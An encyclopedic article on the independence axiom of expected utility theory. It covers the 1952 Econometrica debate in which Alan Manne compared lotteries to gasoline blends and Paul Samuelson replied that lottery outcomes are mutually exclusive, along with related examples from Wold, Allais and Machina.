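# Alan Manne's gasoline-blends objection to the independence axiom and Paul Samuelson's reply

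## Expected utility, the independence axiom and the 1952 debate

The independence axiom is an assumption of expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when the results depend on chance. Roughly, an agent who likes one gamble at least as much as another should still do so when the same chance of a third gamble is mixed into both. In October 1952 the economics journal Econometrica published several short papers on the axiom. Alan Manne, an American economist, compared gambles with blends of gasoline, whose ingredients can raise or lower one another's value. Paul Samuelson of MIT replied that only one of a gamble's possible results can occur, so the results cannot interact. The Swedish statistician Herman Wold contributed an example about lottery tickets for milk and wine.

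### Lotteries, mixtures and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, with a probability for each. Suppose the outcomes are $0, $50 and $100. Lottery P pays $50 for certain (a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1). Lottery Q offers an 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing.

A probability mixture is a lottery that yields one lottery with probability α and another with probability 1−α. Let R be the lottery that pays $0 for certain, and let α be 0.4. Mixing Q with R then gives the agent a 40% chance of playing Q and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 32% chance of $100 and a 68% chance of nothing, and the theory assumes that the two-stage game and this one-stage version are the same object. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, warns that real agents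 may be unable or unwilling to identify the two, though the early followers of the theory all accepted the step.

Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the agent's utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.7 and 1, then P has expected utility 0.7 and Q has 0.8, so the agent prefers Q. Mixing each with R as above reduces these to 0.28 and 0.32. The agent must still prefer Q's mixture, because R adds the same amount to both (here zero) and mixing only shrinks the gap between them by the factor α, from 0.1 to 0.04.

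The independence axiom turns this feature of the arithmetic into a condition on preferences, with no mention of utilities. Write P ≽ Q for "P is at least as good as Q". Then for all lotteries P, Q and R, and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1−α)R ≽ αQ + (1−α)R

In words, P is at least as good as Q if and only if a mixture of P and R is at least as good as a mixture of Q and R in the same proportion.

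### What the axiom adds

Expected utility theory also needs other axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. Continuity rules out jumps in preference. In the version the economist Jacob Marschak gave in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (1951), if Q ranks between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

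These conditions are enough to give every lottery a number, with better lotteries getting higher numbers, but they don't guarantee that the number is a weighted average of utilities. Consider an agent who dislikes spread and scores a lottery by its expected utility minus half the variance of its utility. This agent meets the conditions, since it can compare any two lotteries and its preferences have no cycles or jumps. It prefers Q, which scores 0.72, to P, which scores 0.70. But after mixing with R, it prefers P's mixture, which scores about 0.221, to Q's, which scores about 0.211. The ranking reverses because the variance contains products of probabilities, so R no longer drops out of the comparison. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed that the value of a lottery should depend on both the expectation and the variance of utility, according to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a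 reference page on the history of economic thought.

Adding independence excludes this agent and all others like it. An agent satisfies all the axioms if and only if its ranking of lotteries matches their ranking by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. Preference is then linear in the probabilities, so shifting a percentage point of probability from one given outcome to another is worth the same whatever the rest of the lottery looks like.

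A diagram that goes back to Marschak shows the restriction. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis measures the probability of $0 and the vertical axis the probability of $100. The remaining probability is that of $50, so the corner at the origin is $50 for certain. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. For the expected utility maximizer above, shifting 3 percentage points from $50 to $0 loses 0.021 of utility, and shifting 7 points from $50 to $100 gains the same amount. This 7-to-3 trade-off is the same at every point in the triangle, so the indifference curves are straight lines with the same slope.

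The same picture follows directly from the axiom. If the agent finds two different lotteries P and Q equally good, then mixing each with Q in the same proportion must give two equally good lotteries. Mixing Q with itself gives Q, so every mixture of P and Q is exactly as good as Q. The whole segment between P and Q therefore lies on one indifference curve, which means the curves are straight. If P and Q are each mixed in the same proportion with some R off that line, both move the same fraction of the way towards R. The two new points are equally good by the axiom, and by similar triangles the line joining them is parallel to the line joining P and Q, so the curves are parallel.

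Marschak proved the converse, that an agent who maximizes expected utility must satisfy independence. His proof covers any finite number of outcomes, where the lines become parallel planes. Given the other axioms, independence and expected utility are therefore equivalent, and anyone who accepts completeness, transitivity and continuity but rejects expected utility must give up independence, at least in part. The "betweenness" models of the 1980s, which Fishburn and Wakker mention among the later alternatives in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, impose independence only among lotteries that the agent finds equally good. This keeps the lines straight but lets their slopes differ.

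### Complementarity

In 1952, economists knew a condition from the theory of consumer demand that looked much like the independence axiom, and they had good reason to reject it there.

Complementarity means that one thing is worth more in the presence of another, as a left shoe is with a right shoe. Substitutability is the opposite effect, as when apples are worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears. In Marschak's example, a person might like a country house exactly as much as a city house but prefer the country house with a car to the city house with a car, because a car is more useful in the country. So the rule "if I like A as well as B, then I like A and C as well as B and C" is a bad rule for goods.

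That rule resembles the independence axiom, which says that if an agent is indifferent between P and Q, the agent is also indifferent between P mixed with R and Q mixed with R. The two differ only in what "mixed" means. Marschak thought that much of the confusion came from the word "combination", which people used both for "A and C" and for "either A or C, with such-and-such probabilities".

The suspicion also had a history in consumer theory. Near the end of the nineteenth century, economists usually valued a basket of goods by adding up a separate utility for each good. Irving Fisher had recognised by 1892 that complementarity and substitutability could make such a sum impossible. In the 1940s Samuelson, Wassily Leontief and the Japanese economist Sono worked out conditions for treating goods separately, and Samuelson and Leontief derived the additive form from them. Under these conditions,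 the rate at which a consumer will trade one good for another does not depend on how much of any third good the consumer has. For example, how much coffee a person would give up for a little more milk could not depend on whether there was any sugar in the house, which is hard to believe of real shoppers. Samuelson used the word "independence" for additive utility of this kind, and he later proposed the name "strong independence" for the new axiom about lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker think he probably chose it by analogy.

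The worry comes from more than a shared name. The statistician Leonard Savage recast the axiom as the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two gambles should not depend on states of the world where both give the same result. When the probabilities are known, and only the probabilities of the outcomes matter to the agent, this is equivalent to independence. Fishburn and Wakker show that it is also mathematically the same condition that causes trouble for baskets of goods. For baskets, the condition applies to goods that the consumer will have together, whereas for gambles it applies to states of the world, only one of which will occur. Since the formula is the same, whatever makes the condition reasonable for lotteries and unreasonable for baskets must come from that difference.

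### Where the axiom came from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern theory its first axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with the proof added in 1947). The independence axiom is not among them, which puzzled readers for several years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did express part of the idea behind it when they stressed that the two branches of a mixture are mutually exclusive, so that "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists".

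The French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained the gap in a one-page note in the October 1952 issue. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the mixing operation to what they called utilities, which on the modern reading are classes of equally good lotteries, rather than to the lotteries themselves. To mix the class containing P with the class containing R, one has to pick a member of each, mix those, and see which class the result falls into. This makes sense only if every choice of members leads to the same class. So if P and P′ are equally good, P mixed with R and P′ mixed with R must also be equally good, which is the independence axiom in its indifference form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had therefore assumed the axiom when they wrote down mixtures of classes.

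They defended the step by comparing utility with physical quantities such as mass. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the comparison fails because people often violate the corresponding principle for lotteries. Adding masses also assumes that swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged, but experiments have established this beyond dispute.

Malinvaud was the first to publish this explanation, though Norman Dalkey had given it in a 1949 memorandum at the RAND Corporation. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash had each stated the axiom itself in the same 1950 issue of Econometrica, both in the indifference form. Herman Rubin had stated the stronger "if and only if" version in a 1949 working paper. Marschak had talked with several of these people, but Nash seems to have worked alone, and the letters that Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) collected make it plausible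 that he found the condition by himself. Wakker (2015), in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*, reports from a 1998 meeting that Nash had supposed the condition was already known.

Many writers have nevertheless credited Samuelson with the axiom. Daniel Ellsberg did so in 1954, and the HET Website still lists Samuelson as having proposed it independently of Marschak. The mistake is understandable, because an editorial note in the October 1952 issue attributed the condition to Samuelson, and his own paper there named Marschak, Nash and Dalkey without citing the 1950 articles. But Samuelson said in 1991 that Marschak had been the first to point the axiom out to him, in 1950. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Samuelson was a severe critic of expected utility theory in 1950, though he came to accept it before the debate in print. Samuelson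 does have a claim to the older condition on consumer goods. Wakker, in *Elucidation that Samuelson (1940) was the first to write an independence/separability type condition*, gives him priority for it based on his Harvard thesis.

### The October 1952 issue

The printed exchange followed a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where Samuelson and Savage defended the theory against Allais. Allais's objection to independence, the best known, dates from that year. He asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. He held that very prudent people take the certain 100 million in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. Within each problem, both options have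 an 89% chance of the same outcome. The problems differ only in that outcome, which is 100 million in the first and nothing in the second, so the pair of choices violates the axiom. The papers in Econometrica dealt less with what a prudent person would choose than with what kind of thing a mixture is.

In Econometrica's *Volume 20, Issue 4* they fill nineteen consecutive pages.

| Pages | Contribution | Subject |
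|---|---|---|
| 661–664 | Herman Wold, "Ordinal Preferences or Cardinal Utility?", with notes by G. L. S. Shackle and L. J. Savage | Wold questions whether the theory yields a measurable utility, and offers the example of the milk and wine tickets. |
| 665–669 | Alan Manne, "The Strong Independence Assumption", with a note by A. Charnes | Manne sets probability mixtures beside gasoline blends to cast doubt on the axiom. |
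| 670–678 | Paul Samuelson, "Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom" | Samuelson defends the axiom on the ground that the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive. |
| 679 | Edmond Malinvaud, "Note on von Neumann-Morgenstern's Strong Independence Axiom" | Malinvaud shows where the original theory had assumed the axiom. |

Wold's title refers to a second dispute that ran alongside the one about independence. By the 1930s most economists had settled on ordinal utility, numbers that record only which of two things a person prefers. In expected utility theory, the utilities of outcomes carry more information than that. One may change their zero point and their unit, as with a temperature scale, but any other change can alter which lottery ranks highest. To several economists, including Samuelson in 1950, this looked like a return to the measurable utility that their profession had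 discarded. The independence axiom connects the two disputes, because completeness, transitivity and continuity give only a ranking of lotteries, and independence is needed to get from that ranking to a utility scale for the outcomes.

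## Gasoline blends as a case against the axiom

Alan Manne worked on the scheduling of oil refineries, which is probably why he thought of gasoline when looking for a case against the independence axiom. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published his refinery reports in the years just after the exchange. Porch (1967), in *Economics Department Publications, 1948-1962*, also lists a 1956 book in which Manne described several refinery problems for economists and petroleum engineers. Abraham Charnes, whose note accompanies Manne's paper, knew the same industry. The April 1952 issue of Econometrica (*Volume 20, Issue 2*) contains a 25-page study of aviation gasoline by Charnes, B. Mellon and W. W. Cooper.

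### How refiners predicted octane

The octane number of a gasoline measures how well it resists knocking, in which part of the fuel explodes in the engine instead of burning smoothly. A refinery makes several raw gasolines with different octane numbers and blends them, usually with an additive called tetraethyl lead, into the grades it sells. Each grade has a minimum octane number, so the refiner wants to know a blend's octane number before making it in bulk.

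In *Petroleum Refinery Operations Scheduling*, Manne (1954) studied gasoline blending at the Union Oil Company of California, a business of about $100 million a year. Some properties of a blend were easy to predict. The sulfur content of a half-and-half blend was the average of the two ingredients' sulfur contents, and an index of volatility also varied linearly with the proportions. Octane did not vary linearly. Refiners forecast it on paper but almost always tested the actual mixture in an engine before selling it.

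The usual way to predict a blend's octane number on paper was to take a weighted average of its components' numbers, so equal parts of an 80-octane and a 90-octane gasoline would rate 85. In *Concave Programming for Gasoline Blends* (April 1953), Manne reported that this method seemed satisfactory for many gasolines. But measurements published by Du Bois Eastman in 1941 and by J. S. Bogen and R. N. Nichols in 1949 had cast doubt on it. As the share of the better gasoline increased, the octane number rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the blend tended to rate higher than the weighted average. Manne plotted fifteen of Bogen and Nichols's measurements, five at each of three lead levels. In a sample calculation, the weighted average and the measured curve gave lead requirements that differed by 20%.

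Even so, Manne followed the model of Charnes, Mellon and Cooper and went back to the straight line for the Union Oil study, because the company had no data on the curves. He therefore had first-hand experience of a linear rule that people used for convenience and that engine tests could contradict.

Refiners later found a compact way to write the correction. Morris, Smith and Snee (1994) describe a method that adds an interaction term to the weighted average, that is, a term that depends on the product of two shares. For two gasolines with octane numbers O₁ and O₂ and shares x₁ and x₂, the formula is

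octane = x₁O₁ + x₂O₂ + b·x₁x₂

The coefficient b comes from testing each gasoline alone and then a half-and-half blend. In that blend the product of the shares is a quarter, so b is four times the blend's measured octane minus the average of the two gasolines' octanes, or 4 × (measured − average). A half-and-half blend of alkylate and light cracked gasoline, two common refinery products, rated 0.6 below the average, so b is −2.4. The resulting curve matched the measurements at 20, 40, 60 and 80% alkylate to within experimental error.

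Other pairs have positive coefficients. Morris and colleagues advise refiners to put those pairs in the same grade of gasoline and to keep pairs with negative coefficients apart. They estimate that a poor blending scheme can cost a large refinery $1 million a year or more.

### From gasoline to lotteries

Manne's argument can be reconstructed from the comparison in his paper's title. Swapping one ingredient of a gasoline blend for another with the same octane number can change the octane of the blend. Gasoline is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that if P is at least as good as Q, using P in place of Q in a mixture does no harm. The independence axiom looks obvious when it is read as an instance of that claim. If the axiom is true of probability mixtures, something other than the mere idea of mixing must make it true, and its defenders need to give a reason that applies to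 lotteries but not to gasoline.

The arithmetic of mixing can't justify the independence axiom, because gasoline blends and probability mixtures share it. Adding an equal volume of pure C to a blend of half A and half C gives a blend of a quarter A and three quarters C. Likewise, tossing a coin between getting C for certain and playing a lottery with equal chances of A and C gives a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C. For both blends and lotteries, mixing something with itself changes nothing, and the order of the ingredients is irrelevant. If these facts alone proved the axiom, they would also prove that octane blends linearly, as sulfur does, which is false.

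Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with mass, which follows the linear rule. They could equally have chosen sulfur content, which also follows it. But the dispute is over whether utility follows the rule or departs from it as octane does, so using mass as the model assumes the answer.

The argument leaves the axiom unproven but does not show that it is false, because the fact that gasolines interact is no evidence that chances do. Rejecting the axiom outright would require a case about lotteries, such as Allais's, where the choices that violate it seem reasonable.

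### Why two gasolines are not enough

A curve in the octane numbers does not by itself violate the independence axiom, because the axiom is about rankings and a curve can leave a ranking unchanged. In the two-ingredient blends that Manne plotted, more of the better gasoline always meant a higher octane number, so ranking the blends by octane is the same as ranking them by their share of the better gasoline. Adding the same amount of a third blend of the same two ingredients to each of two blends never changes which has the larger share, so the axiom holds. One could even rescale the octane numbers to make the curve a straight line.

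A real failure needs at least three ingredients, with different interactions among them. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Gasolines A and B each rate 90 and gasoline C rates 80. The shares of the three in a blend are a, b and c, which add up to 1, and the octane number of the blend is

octane = 90a + 90b + 80c + 8ac − 4bc

A and C raise each other's value, B and C lower each other's, and A and B do not interact. The table shows the calculations for six blends.

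| Blend | Weighted average | Interaction | Octane |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| All B | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 1/2 A, 1/2 C | 85 | +2 | 87 |
| 1/2 B, 1/2 C | 85 | −1 | 84 |
| 1/4 A, 3/4 C | 82.5 | +1.5 | 84 |
| 1/8 A, 1/4 B, 5/8 C | 83.75 | 0 | 83.75 |

Gasolines A and B have the same octane rating on their own, but when each is mixed with an equal amount of gasoline C, the blend with A is rated 87 and the blend with B is rated 84. Rescaling can't remove this difference, because any scale that keeps the ratings in order still rates A and B equally and the blend with A above the blend with B.

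Refiners use the term "blending value" for the octane number an ingredient effectively contributes to a particular blend. Morris and colleagues find it by drawing a tangent to the blending curve. In the half-and-half blend of A and C, A has a blending value of 92 and C has 82, which average to 87. In the blend of B and C, B has 89 and C has 79. C therefore contributes three more points when blended with A than with B, which is complementarity in the ordinary sense of the word.

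Morris and colleagues point out that an ingredient that interacts with no others still dilutes any pairs of ingredients in the blend that interact beneficially, so its blending value is lower than its own octane number.

### The same formula as a ranking of lotteries

Now let a, b and c be the probabilities of outcomes A, B and C in a lottery, and let the formula give the lottery's value to some agent. This agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and getting B for certain, and finds C worse than either. The table still applies, with probabilities in place of shares.

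Every lottery gets a number, and the number has no jumps, so the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

The agent also sensibly always prefers a lower chance of C. Moving probability from C to A changes the value at a rate of 10 − 8a + 4b + 8c, and moving it from C to B does so at a rate of 10 − 8a + 4b − 4c. Neither rate falls below 2, which both reach when A is certain. Each percentage point moved from C to A or B therefore raises the value by at least 0.02.

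But independence fails. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so the axiom requires it to be indifferent between an even chance of A or C and an even chance of B or C. Instead, it values the first at 87 and the second at 84.

In the triangle diagram, the agent's indifference curves are not even straight. The lottery with equal chances of B and C has a value of 84, as does the lottery with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C. A coin toss between these two gives the lottery in the last row of the table, which has a value of 83.75, so the mixture is worse than either part.

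Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already excluded this by requiring a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the justification was again that complementarity could not arise. The requirement is weaker than independence. Milton Friedman and Savage claimed in 1948 that it was enough to give expected utility, but Samuelson convinced Savage in 1950 that it was not.

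### A weakness in the example, and a repair

The example depends on treating A and B differently when each is combined with C, although they are equally good alone. This causes a problem if there is a fourth outcome. Suppose A′ is a slightly worse version of A, with a value of 89 alone and the same interaction with C. A lottery with a 50% chance of A′ and a 50% chance of C has a value of 86.5, so the agent prefers it to the lottery with B and C, which has a value of 84. Now suppose one coin toss settles both lotteries. If it lands heads, the first lottery gives A′ and the second gives B, which is better. If it lands tails, both give C. The agent has therefore chosen a lottery that can turn out worse than the other and never better.

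This violates dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is at least as good whatever the outcome of chance, and better in at least one case. Dominance is much harder to give up than independence, and a defender of the axiom could fairly say the A, B, C agent looked reasonable only because the list of outcomes was short.

Other interaction terms avoid the problem, such as those of the earlier agent who subtracts half the variance of utility from expected utility. They depend only on how good the outcomes are, so that agent treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, as they did there, and let m be the expected utility of a lottery. Moving a small probability from an outcome with utility u to a better one with utility v changes the score, per unit of probability moved, by

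(v − u) × (1 + m − (u + v)/2)

Both factors are positive, because v is greater than u and the average of u and v is less than 1. Improving any part of a lottery therefore improves its score, so this agent never prefers a dominated lottery.

So complementarity between chances is logically possible. An agent's preferences can be complete, transitive and continuous, and can respect dominance, while the value of a chance of one outcome depends on what the other chances are. But the formula doesn't give the agent a reason to have such preferences. A refiner can justify coefficients of +8 for one pair of gasolines and −4 for another with an engine test, where the ingredients burn together in the same cylinder. An agent who assigns the same coefficients to pairs of chances has to explain how the chances could interact in a similar way. Samuelson replied that they can't, because only one of the outcomes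 will ever occur.

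## Mutually exclusive outcomes: Samuelson's reply and Wold's milk and wine tickets

Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, based his defence of the axiom on the fact that a lottery yields only one of its prizes.

Suppose an agent thinks lottery P is at least as good as lottery Q and has to choose between two gambles on the same coin, which may be biased. One gamble gives P on heads, the other gives Q on heads, and both give lottery R on tails.

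1. On tails the agent gets R whichever gamble it chose, so tails gives it no reason to favour either.
2. On heads it gets P from one gamble and Q from the other.
3. If heads comes up, tails does not, so R will not be there to make P or Q better or worse.
4. The agent should therefore rank the gambles as it ranks P and Q, which is what the independence axiom requires.

Gasoline fails at step 3 because its ingredients burn together. As Selden (2013) summarises Samuelson's reasoning in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, only one side of a coin can come up on a toss, so R cannot "contaminate" the choice between P and Q.

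Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already stressed that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive. Fishburn and Wakker point out that Dalkey repeated the argument in his 1949 memorandum and that Marschak used it in 1951.

### How Samuelson changed his mind

Samuelson had at first opposed expected utility theory, and between mid-April and early May 1950 he wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, according to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016). He regarded the theory as no more than a simple approximation, according to the blog post *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), which draws on Moscati's article. Savage, Friedman and Marschak all wrote to persuade him, at first with poor arguments. Friedman and Savage had used the theory to infer the shape of people's utility for money from their buying both insurance and lottery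 tickets. Samuelson replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

According to the blog post, one sentence in a letter from Savage changed Samuelson's mind. Savage wrote that if action I never has a better consequence than action II, and has a worse one in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". Fishburn and Wakker say that Savage first persuaded him with a book-making argument. This may be the same point in another form, since a bookmaker's ideal is a set of bets that the customer loses however the race ends. That summer Samuelson found a reason he thought was better, which he later attributed to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

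Savage's sentence looks like a statement of dominance, which does not imply independence. The agent who subtracts half the variance from expected utility never prefers a dominated lottery but still violates the independence axiom. The sentence implies independence only if the "consequences" can themselves be lotteries.

That agent preferred an 80% chance of $100 (Q) to a certain $50 (P), but reversed the ranking when each was 40% likely to be played. If the consequence of the 40% event is "playing P" or "playing Q", the agent has chosen the action with the worse consequence, so its choice is wrong by Savage's sentence. If consequences are sums of money, it has done nothing wrong, because P pays $50 in some cases where Q pays nothing. The sentence is therefore persuasive only to someone who already agrees that placing two lotteries inside a larger one should not change their ranking.

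### Goods that go together

Samuelson's reply helps answer the most common worry about the axiom, that it ignores complementary goods. Suppose a consumer's utility for a bundle of milk and wine is √(milk × wine), so either good is worthless without the other. One unit of each, the bundle (1,1), has utility 1. Two units of milk alone, (2,0), and two units of wine alone, (0,2), each have utility 0.

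Combining half of each one-good bundle gives (1,1), which has a utility of 1. A coin toss between the one-good bundles has an expected utility of 0, because the consumer gets either milk without wine or wine without milk. The consumer maximizes expected utility, so these preferences satisfy the independence axiom even though the goods are extremely strong complements. The complementarity affects only the utility of each single outcome, which the axiom does not restrict.

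Selden gives a formula for a consumer who does get this wrong. It averages √milk over the whole lottery, averages √wine separately, and multiplies the two averages. For a bundle received with certainty, this gives √(milk × wine), as before. But for the coin toss between (2,0) and (0,2), each average is about 0.71, so the toss scores 0.5. A consumer who follows the formula would give up a certain bundle of (0.1, 0.1), worth 0.1, for a toss that always yields a bundle worth 0. Step 3 is a complete answer to this consumer, who treats the milk from heads as if it could be drunk with the wine from tails.

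Selden uses the formula to show that a consumer can satisfy independence for lotteries over milk with the wine held fixed, and for lotteries over wine with the milk held fixed, and still violate it when both vary. In Selden's example, two lotteries each score 1.125, but mixing each evenly with the same small bundle gives scores of 0.625 and 0.6125. Independence for a single good extends to lotteries over both if one adds an axiom that lets any bundle in a lottery be replaced with another that is equally good when received for certain.

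A travel example from HET Website shows how easy the mistake is. One agency offers an 80% chance of a ticket to Paris and another an 80% chance of a ticket to London, and both give vouchers for London theatres the other 20% of the time. The vouchers come instead of the trip, so it doesn't matter that they would go well with a trip to London. Someone who overlooks this may think the axiom is wrong to disregard that match when applied to a traveller who prefers Paris. If the vouchers came with the trip, "London with vouchers" would be a new outcome, and the traveller could prefer it to Paris with the same vouchers without violating the axiom.

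### How often is the draw?

*Ordinal Preferences or Cardinal Utility?* (Wold, Shackle and Savage, 1952) includes Herman Wold's example of tickets that pay their holder weekly quantities of milk and wine. As a case against the axiom, the example would concern someone who likes a weekly supply of milk exactly as much as a weekly supply of wine, but would rather have some of both. If a ticket with a chance of each is at all like having some of each, that person should prefer it to a certain supply of either, a preference the axiom forbids.

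Samuelson discussed the tickets in his own paper and observed, as Selden recounts, that essentially the same axioms apply whether the prizes are sums of money or bundles of goods. In the second case, each possible prize is a whole bundle, and the bundles are mutually exclusive, just as sums of money are.

Whether this answers the example depends on whether the tickets for weekly quantities involve a single draw that settles every delivery or a new draw each week. Suppose the consumer has utility √(milk × wine), and each week's delivery is equally likely to be two units of milk or two of wine. With a single draw, the consumer gets only one of the goods all year, so the year's utility is 0.

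With weekly draws, the prizes accumulate. After two weeks there is an even chance that the consumer has had both. If the consumer cares about average consumption over the period, and the milk keeps, the expected utility is 0.5 for two weeks, about 0.81 for four, and about 0.99 for a year, which is almost as good as getting (1,1) for certain every week.

So if Wold had weekly draws in mind, the holder is right to prefer the ticket, and milk and wine are not mutually exclusive outcomes. This preference does not violate the axiom, because a ticket with weekly draws is a lottery over every possible sequence of 52 deliveries, not a probability mixture of "milk all year" and "wine all year". All but two of those sequences contain both goods. The complete sequences are mutually exclusive, so the axiom applies to them. Samuelson's reply therefore works only if each outcome includes everything the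 agent will get that affects the outcome's value.

### Before the coin lands

At the Paris conference, Allais objected that Samuelson was working backwards from what the agent would prefer after the coin had landed. Mongin finds that nobody else there noticed this. An agent choosing before the toss faces the whole lottery, and Allais saw no reason why it should ignore how R combines with P or with Q. An agent that dislikes spread takes this into account, because spread is a property of the whole lottery rather than of any single outcome. Samuelson's paper in Econometrica repeats the argument without mentioning the objection.

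Because the prizes are mutually exclusive, they can't interact as gasolines do in an engine. Deriving the axiom from this also requires assuming that an agent should care about a lottery only through what each outcome would be worth if it happened. That is an assumption about what is worth caring about, and it doesn't follow from the fact that a coin can't land both heads and tails. Many people do find it natural, and an agent that cares about the spread of outcomes for its own sake owes some explanation of why.

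Mongin also objects that Samuelson lines up the two gambles in a way that suits his argument, with R on the same side of the coin in both. If the coin is fair, "P on heads, R on tails" can instead be compared with "R on heads, Q on tails". The probabilities are the same as in the original choice, but neither side of the coin gives R in both gambles, so step 1 does not apply.

This objection seems weaker than Allais's. Anyone who agrees that only the probabilities matter must rank the gambles the same way under either arrangement, so if they accept the argument for one, they must accept it for the other. The objection does show that the argument has a second premise, that only the probabilities matter, which an agent who cares which prize goes with which side of the coin could reject.

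### A parent with one treat

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected, on grounds of fairness, to John Harsanyi's use of expected utility theory for choices on behalf of a whole society. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, recast the objection as a story about a mother with two children and one indivisible treat. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright.

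The axiom requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be as good as each of them, so she violates it. Her preference fits the refiners' formula. Let a and b be the children's chances of getting the treat, and let the value of the lottery be a + b + 0.4ab, with the coefficient 0.4 invented for illustration. A certain gift to either child scores 1, and a fair toss scores 1.1.

Either the daughter or the son gets the treat, so the two outcomes cannot physically interact, and each is worth 1. The extra 0.1 comes from the chance that the losing child had, which step 3 requires the agent to disregard. In Machina's story, the son loses the toss and asks for another because his mother prefers tossing to giving his sister the treat outright. She answers that he has had his chance, so the possibility that he could have won still matters to her after the coin has landed.

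The mother's preference also conflicts with dominance, if "who gets the treat" fully describes the outcome. Suppose she could give her daughter a slightly larger treat, worth 1.05, without tossing. That is better than either result of the toss, yet she still prefers to toss. The preferences of the A, B, C agent in the gasoline example also conflicted with dominance, which was a good reason to distrust that example. But most people would agree with the mother, which suggests that the description of the outcome is incomplete.

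### Allais's sure prize

A person can make Allais's choices without violating dominance. Savage later presented the choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with the prizes changed to dollars, and Mongin reproduces this arrangement.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Problem 1, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
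| Problem 2, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Problem 2, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Allais's prudent person takes the safe gamble in Problem 1 and the risky one in Problem 2. If the utility of $0 is 0, choosing the safe gamble in Problem 1 requires 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $2,500,000. Choosing the risky one in Problem 2 requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices.

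Savage himself had made these choices when Allais first gave him such a problem. He changed his mind after noticing that tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes within a problem. Without those tickets the two problems are identical, and Savage settled on the safe gamble in both. His reasoning is Samuelson's step 1 applied to tickets instead of a coin.

Allais's simplest answer was that a prudent person values certainty in itself. Problem 1 offers a fortune without risk, while Problem 2 offers no sure prize. Allais also argued that chances can be complementary. Eleven chances in a hundred of winning $500,000 add more value when the other 89 also pay $500,000, because together they make the prize certain, than when the other 89 pay nothing.

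A grimmer example suggests that more than certainty is involved. The French engineer Morlat presented it at the Paris conference before Allais's version circulated.

| Lottery | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| Problem 1, riskier | 2% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
| Problem 2, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| Problem 2, riskier | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

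In both problems, choosing the riskier lottery adds one percentage point to the chance of death and replaces an even chance of 2,000 francs with an even chance of a million. Morlat reported that many people chose the safer lottery in Problem 1 and the riskier one in Problem 2, where the risks of death seemed very similar, and he did not think them unreasonable. None of the four lotteries has a certain outcome, but a 1% risk is close enough to safety that the attraction of certainty may still affect people's choices.

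Such choices could be slips that people would correct once they saw the common outcomes. Experiments that Mongin reviews give this limited support. When MacCrimmon (1968) presented a similar problem using numbered balls, which made the common outcomes easy to see, about 40% of subjects still chose as Allais predicted. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people an argument against the choice they had made and asked them to choose again, and some still violated the axiom. In a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larsson, subjects on average rated a rule of preferring certainty above rules based on expected utility, but there were only 19 subjects, and they tended to agree with every rule. These results count against attributing all such choices to inattention, though they don't show that the choices are rational.

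### Describing the outcomes more fully

A defender of the axiom can accept the mother's choice and Allais's choices and still deny that they violate it. Perhaps "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her". If so, the toss is not a mixture of the two outright gifts, and the axiom does not apply. The conflict with dominance also disappears if the fairness of the toss matters more to the mother than the extra size of the treat.

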